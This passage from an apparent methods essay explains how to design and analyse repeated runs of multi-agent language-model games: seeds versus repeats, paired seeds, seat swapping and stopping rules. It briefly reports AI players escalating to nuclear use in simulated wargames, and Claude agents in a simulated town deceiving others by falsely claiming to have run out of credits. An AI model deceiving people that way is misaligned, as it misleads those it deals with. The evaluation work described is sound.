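Any difference between two of these matches could therefore come from the models, the scenarios or chance. The scenarios may well matter, since GPT-5.2's behaviour varied so much between them in the tournament. The alliance scenario allows a comparison with cross-play. Claude against Gemini reached 850 on the paper's escalation scale, where full nuclear war is 1,000, and GPT-5.2 against Claude reached 575, while two GPT-5.2s never exceeded 125. This suggests that the restraint came from having GPT-5.2 in both seats, but there was only one game of each kind.

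Chance could easily have changed the outcome of Claude's match. On Turn 5, one copy was nearly four points behind and close to losing. On Turn 7, it threatened a strategic nuclear attack while the other copy chose a much lower level of escalation, and it won the game that turn. If the other copy had sampled a more aggressive response, the match might have continued or gone the other way.

Despite this, the paper uses the mirror matches to support a general claim, repeated in its abstract, that two players escalate faster when they find each other's threats credible. Claude's copies had high credibility and escalated quickly. But GPT-5.2's copies also had high credibility, and they played the longest and calmest game in the table. Gemini's copies had low credibility and were the first to take a nuclear step. One game per model is too few to establish a relationship in either direction, and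 at face value the results fit the claim poorly.

A single mirror match can show that something is possible. For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 can get through a 40-turn crisis without using nuclear weapons, and two copies of Claude can reach nuclear threats within a week of game turns. One match can therefore refute a claim that a model never or always does something, and the transcript can suggest explanations to test. But we can't compare how often two models use nuclear weapons from one match each, because Fisher's test gives *p* = 1 even if one model uses them and the other doesn't.

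Ten mirror matches per model in the same scenario would have given much better evidence and taken only 30 games, nine more than the whole tournament. If one model's copies had crossed the threshold in nine of ten games and another's in two of ten, the difference would have been clear (*p* = 0.005).

### When more runs don't help

In September 2026, League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* described a similar wargame with very different results. AI players controlled two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they demonstrated nuclear weapons. Next, the experimenters gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found ways out of the crisis. Finally, the experimenters told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

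League and Dawson suggest that models may escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, and not because of dispositions learned from the large amount of writing about coercion and deterrence in their training data. They say that their three cases, with only a few runs of each, can't distinguish between these explanations. If each case had been run three times, for example, and the models had used nuclear weapons in every run of the last case but in none of the others, Fisher's test would give *p* = 0.01 for the last case against the first two combined. That would be reasonable evidence that the new objective mattered in this game.

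It still wouldn't explain why the results differed from Payne's. League and Dawson point out that their players could make any move and initially had no assigned goals, while Payne's chose from a fixed menu. The experimenters don't know which difference mattered. The two explanations may also both be partly right. The players in Payne's alliance scenario had the same rules and much the same instructions, yet the level of escalation seemed to depend on which models were playing. To separate the factors, an evaluator could run mirror matches of each model with and without an assigned objective, and with and without a menu. Ten runs of each of the four combinations per model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between near-universal and occasional nuclear use.

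A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that would shrink if the evaluator repeated the same test. Running Payne's tournament 10,000 times with the same models and scenarios would give the rate of nuclear use almost exactly, but only for a game in which escalation wins territory, strategic threats count in full only after someone has crossed the tactical threshold, and one scenario tells both players that whoever strikes first will probably survive. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the agents "routinely" use battlefield nuclear weapons, which was true of this game. Testing whether it also holds for models advising a real government would require different scenarios, objectives and rules, and comparisons with what people do in the same games.

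The same limit applies to the simulated towns. More runs of the same towns can't show whether the agents would behave the same way in the real world, a question raised in the headline of Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. More runs also can't make up for a measure that leaves something out. The Claude town had no crimes because only punches, thefts and acts of arson counted as crimes. But Akkil and colleagues compared what the agents told each other with the record of their credits, and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent had deceived others, mostly by claiming to have run out of credits and asking for more. No other town had as many confirmed cases.

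## Dividing runs between seeds and repeats

An evaluator with 50 mirror matches to run per model could play 50 starting positions once each or ten positions five times each. The second design usually gives a less precise average for the same number of matches. If three of the ten positions are unusually easy, the 15 runs on them tend to score high, and repeating those positions doesn't correct this.

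Suppose a study uses S seeds with R runs on each. Between-seed variance measures how much the model's average result differs from one starting position to another. Within-seed variance measures how much runs from the same position differ, mainly because of randomness in the generated text. Then

variance of the mean = between-seed variance / S + within-seed variance / (S × R)

Extra repeats shrink only the second term, while extra seeds shrink both.

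If the total variance of a single run is 1 and 30% of it is between seeds, the average over ten seeds with five repeats each has a variance of 0.3/10 + 0.7/50 = 0.044. With 50 seeds and one run each, the variance is 0.3/50 + 0.7/50 = 0.020. The average of *n* independent runs has a variance of 1/*n*, so the ten-seed design is as precise as 1/0.044, or about 23, independent runs. The table gives the equivalent number for other ways of dividing the 50 runs.

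| Design | 10% of variance between seeds | 30% between seeds | 60% between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seeds, 1 run each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 seeds, 2 runs each | 45 | 38 | 31 |
| 10 seeds, 5 runs each | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| 5 seeds, 10 runs each | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| 1 seed, 50 runs | 8 | 3 | 2 |

If 30% of the variance lies between seeds, ten seeds can give no more precision than about 33 independent runs (10/0.3), however many times the evaluator repeats each seed.

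The confidence interval must also account for the grouping of runs by seed. If efficiency varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the ten-seed design has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points, calculated from the ten seed averages. Treating the 50 runs as independent would give a margin of about 5.6 points, and that interval would miss the true average nearly one time in five.

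### When to repeat a seed

Repeats are the only way to measure how much a model varies on one setup. Suppose two models both average 70% efficiency, but from any given position one always gets about 70% while the other gets either 40% or 100%. With one run per seed, the second model would look the same as a model that does well on some positions and badly on others. The difference matters to someone whose agent will negotiate a particular contract only once.

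If the question is about a single scenario, such as the job offer that Zhu and colleagues used, every run is a repeat.

Repeats also make sense when a new setup costs much more than another run. For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean is smallest when

R = √[(cost of a new setup / cost of a run) × (within-seed variance / between-seed variance)]

If 30% of the variance is between seeds and preparing a new setup takes as much work as four runs, about three runs per seed is best. If a program can generate new setups with almost no work, one run per seed is best.

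The scenarios in *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) took a lot of work to build. The system uses language models to design games that might elicit a behaviour such as deception or betrayal. It turned 177 of 436 combinations of a behaviour and an existing game into usable scenarios, and added 27 from newly invented games. Each of five models then played every scenario three times, against scripted opponents, Claude Haiku 4.5 or a mixture of the two.

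The researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of individual runs. For cooperation, 681 usable runs gave an average attempt rate of 79.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.6% to 88.9%. About 67 independent runs would have given an interval of that width. Across the six behaviours, the published intervals imply that between a quarter and two-thirds of the variance lay between scenarios. The estimates are rough, and different games probably vary more than different seeds of one game, but they suggest that 30% is a reasonable share to assume when planning.

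### Using the same seeds for both models

When comparing two models, the evaluator can have both play the same starting positions and subtract one result from the other on each seed. A position that is easy for both then has less effect on the comparison. If each model plays *n* seeds once,

variance of the difference = (variance of A + variance of B) / *n* − 2 × covariance / *n*

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to do well on the same seeds. With different seeds for each model, the covariance is zero and the last term disappears.

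If both models have the same variance σ² and their results have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. At a correlation of 0.5, sharing seeds halves the variance, as much as doubling the number of runs would. Distinguishing deal rates of 50% and 70% took about 90 runs per model in the earlier calculation, and with this correlation it would take about 45. At a correlation of 0, sharing seeds doesn't change the variance. A negative correlation raises it, by 50% at −0.5, compared with separate seeds.

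Sharma (2025) derived this result in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* and tested it in an economic simulation where 100 households and a government learn by trial and error. The government sets taxes and spending, and in one version it can also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma measured how this option changed the economy under three government objectives: raising output, reducing inequality, and doing both. Each objective had 44 runs, with both versions run on the same 22 seeds.

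The two versions' results were highly correlated across seeds, with correlations ranging from 0.68 for wealth inequality when the government pursued output to 0.99 for output when it pursued both goals. The table shows the estimated effects of the basic income when the government pursued both goals. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired by seed | 95% interval, treated as independent |
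|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to 0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (100,000s) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both columns of intervals come from the same 44 runs, so only the method of analysis differs. Across all three objectives and four outcomes, the paired intervals were between 10% and 60% as wide as the independent ones. Four of the 12 paired intervals excluded zero (the one for income inequality barely did), while none of the independent intervals did.

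Pairing never widened an interval in this study, but eight paired intervals still included zero, so most of the questions remained unsettled. Sharma warns, on theoretical grounds, that pairing does harm if the correlation is negative, and that it helps less if the seed doesn't control the main sources of randomness or if the two systems use the seed for different things.

The correlations were so high for a reason that may not apply to language models. In the simulation, the seed fixed everything random, including how the government and the households learned. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few types of tax policy emerged from learning, and that the basic income adjusted that policy only slightly. When the government pursued both goals, adding the basic income changed output only about 6% as much as changing the seed did.

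### What a shared seed leaves to chance

In a match between language models, the setup seed controls much less, because it goes to the game program, not the model, which often runs on a provider's server. Some providers also accept a sampling seed, but they generally don't guarantee identical text, because changes in their software or in how a server groups requests can slightly alter the calculations. Even with perfect control over sampling, two different models would turn the same random numbers into different words.

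This limits the gain from sharing seeds. If 30% of each model's variance lies between seeds, the correlation between their results can't exceed 0.3, because the other 70% is unrelated between the models. It reaches 0.3 only if the same positions are good for both models, and to the same degree. The table shows the variance of the difference between two models when each plays 50 runs, with the variance of a single run again set to 1.

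| Seeds | 10 seeds, 5 runs each | 50 seeds, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds for each model | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| Shared seeds, average results correlated at 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| Shared seeds, average results perfectly correlated | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The correlation in the table is between the models' long-run averages on each seed. If it is perfect, the between-seed variance cancels, and ten seeds are as good as 50 for comparing the models. The evaluator seldom knows the correlation in advance, so 50 seeds are safer.

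The correlation also tends to fall as the players' choices diverge. Suppose a game rolls dice for every attack and draws all its random numbers from one sequence. If A's copies attack once more than B's, every later roll in the two matches uses a different number from the sequence. Giving each turn or type of event its own sequence prevents this, but the positions can still differ. A storm that destroys A's harvest on turn 12 won't affect B's copies if they never planted anything.

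Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, used shared seeds under better conditions. Trained Hanabi agents played the same 1,000 shuffled decks with and without one common type of play. Blocking that play lowered the average score by 0.39 points out of 25 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). The agents always chose their top-rated action, so repeating a run on the same deck should have produced an identical game and added no information. But the two games on a deck, with and without the block, could still diverge. When a player gives a hint instead of the blocked play, they don't draw a new card, and the next card in the deck goes to their partner.

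The scoring method also affects the gain from pairing. In a bargaining game, a seed with valuable items raises both models' total points, which makes their results correlated. Dividing each total by the highest total possible on that seed removes much of this shared variation, so pairing helps less.

### Swapping seats on one seed

In cross-play between A and B, replaying a seed with the seats swapped cancels the advantage the deal gives one seat. Suppose a deal favours seat 1 by an amount L. A's score is its usual margin over B plus L when it plays from seat 1, and that margin minus L when it plays from seat 2. Averaging the two scores removes L, so the only remaining noise is the randomness of play.

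The two matches count as one observation when calculating the interval. Treating them as independent makes the interval too wide here, because luck that helps A in one match hurts it in the other. When Plomecka and colleagues resampled the two matches together, the intervals narrowed to 88% of their former width in bargaining and 90% in poker. This had little effect on their ranking of 39 models over ten games, where the number of pairs they could tell apart rose from 691 to 693 out of 741. Several of the games, such as chess, have no random deal to cancel.

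The gain depends on completing both matches, so if only one has been scheduled, their software keeps the other in the queue even after the ranking of the two models seems settled.

### Counting each match once

Team games can also cause one result to be counted several times. When *k* copies of one model play *k* copies of another, the team result is a single observation. But the software that schedules matches for Plomecka and colleagues compared every player on one team with every player on the other, so a match between teams of *k* entered its statistical fit as *k*² identical records, or four for teams of two.

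Four copies of each record make the standard error half as large as it should be. If the data support 80% confidence that A is better than B, the fit will give about 95%. The scheduler assigns fewer matches once confidence passes 95%, so it could stop early on weak evidence.

In simulations of the two team games, counting each match once reduced the errors:

| Game | Matches saved, four records | Matches saved, one record | Wrong order among confident pairs, four records | Wrong order, one record |
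|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word Association | 79.6% | 69.2% | 1.68% | 0.26% |
| Coin Game | 75.6% | 62.8% | 0.43% | 0.03% |

Error rates were low either way, but with four records they were about six times as high in one game and 14 times in the other. The published ranking wasn't affected because it counts each match once.

Games with more than two sides also produce several comparisons per match. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games, with 12 combinations of model and scaffold. Each match gives three pairwise results, so the 48 matches of each game give 144. If one player blocks another and lets the third win, all three results reflect that move.

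The researchers therefore resampled whole matches, keeping all the players' results from each match together. For each game, they drew matches at random from those played, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. They did this 5,000 times and took the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. GPT-5.6 Sol outranked 75.6% of its opponents with one scaffold and 75.4% with another. The interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3 percentage points, so 480 matches were too few to tell which scaffold was better.

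To compare scaffolds directly, Zhang and colleagues ran four matches per scenario, keeping the setup seed and the tested player's seat fixed. Because these matches shared a starting position, the researchers resampled whole scenarios. The same method suits mirror matches. With ten seeds and five repeats, each resample draws ten seeds at random with replacement and includes all five runs of each. If two models share the seeds, each draw includes both models' runs on that seed. Confidence intervals from so few seeds still tend to be somewhat too narrow.

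### Separately trained copies

Developers who want to know how well a training method works, not just how well one model does, have to treat each training run as an observation. For most levels of a training method, Fukushima and Puphal had five Hanabi agents, each from a separate training run. They compared how often a player's cards failed with the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints. A larger gap suggests that players rely more on conventions.

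In mirror matches at the highest level, one agent had a gap of 21.68 percentage points, ±0.34, over 1,000 games. But across the five training runs, the gap had a standard deviation of 1.53 points. Treating the training runs as the sample gives an average gap of 21.1 points, with a margin of about 1.9. This wider interval is the better guide to what another training run would produce, because the narrower one describes only one trained agent.

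The researchers also paired agents from different levels. They tested seven pairs of levels, with five agents on each side. For each pair, they played all 25 combinations of agents 200 times, for 35,000 games in all. When level 5 played level 1, the higher-level player's gap was 7.77 points larger on average (95% confidence interval 7.33 to 8.20), and it was larger in all 25 combinations. When level 5 played level 2, the higher-level player's gap was only 0.64 points larger on average (0.22 to 1.07).

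The researchers calculated these intervals as if the 25 results were independent, and they caution that the intervals may be too narrow because the combinations share agents. Ten agents produced the 25 results, and each took part in five, so one unusual level 2 agent would affect a fifth of the data. If all the variation due to training came from the agents on one side, the interval for level 5 against level 2 would be more than twice as wide and would include zero. The difference between levels 5 and 1 would still be clear. The lower-level agent always had the first seat, so a small difference could also come from the seat.

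Evaluators of commercial models usually can't do this, because the developer releases only one training run.

### Planning the runs

The evaluator should start with a small pilot that has both seeds and repeats, for example 12 seeds with three runs each for both models. The within-seed variance is the average of the variances among the three runs on each seed. The averages for the 12 seeds also vary partly because of chance within each seed, so

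between-seed variance = variance of the seed averages − within-seed variance / R

As an invented example, suppose that each model has three runs per seed, a within-seed variance in efficiency of 280, and a variance of 213 among its seed averages. The between-seed variance is then 213 − 280/3, or about 120, which is 30% of the total variance of 400. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the evaluator can use zero.

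A pilot with 12 seeds gives only a rough estimate, and these figures are compatible with a between-seed variance anywhere from about 15 to 520. This uncertainty favours more seeds over more repeats, because many seeds with one run each work well whatever share of the variance comes from the seeds. The evaluator could also repeat about 20 of the seeds in the main study to better estimate how much the models vary on one setup.

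Next, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. Detecting a 6-point difference with 80% power requires the variance of the difference to be no more than (6/2.8)², or about 4.6. With one run per seed and different seeds for each model, this takes 2 × 400/4.6, or about 175 runs per model. If the pilot shows a covariance of 80 between the two models' seed averages, sharing seeds reduces the number to 2 × (400 − 80)/4.6, or about 140. If the budget doesn't cover 140 runs per model, it is better to accept a larger detectable difference before starting than to repeat the same few seeds.

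The last decision is when to stop. If an evaluator compares two equally good models after each fifth of the planned runs and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, the chance of finding a false difference is about 14% instead of 5%. The simplest solution is to analyse the results once, after a fixed number of runs. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop halfway can plan two analyses and require *p* below about 0.029 in each, which keeps the total risk at 5%.

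A ranking of many models can use a more flexible rule that adjusts the number of matches for each pair. The scheduler of Plomecka and colleagues starts with a target for each pair, usually 20 matches per seat order. As its confidence about which model is better rises, the target falls, to 78% of the original at 98% confidence and 48% at 99%. The researchers tested it on a completed chess tournament of 6,120 games. It used 1,462 of them and put 1.1% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. They describe the confidence value as a signal for scheduling, not a calibrated probability, so it shouldn't replace a significance test.

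Before the main runs begin, the evaluator should write down the chosen rule, the list of seeds, the number of repeats, the main outcome and how failed runs will be treated. The main runs should use new seeds, so positions that looked promising in the pilot don't influence the result.
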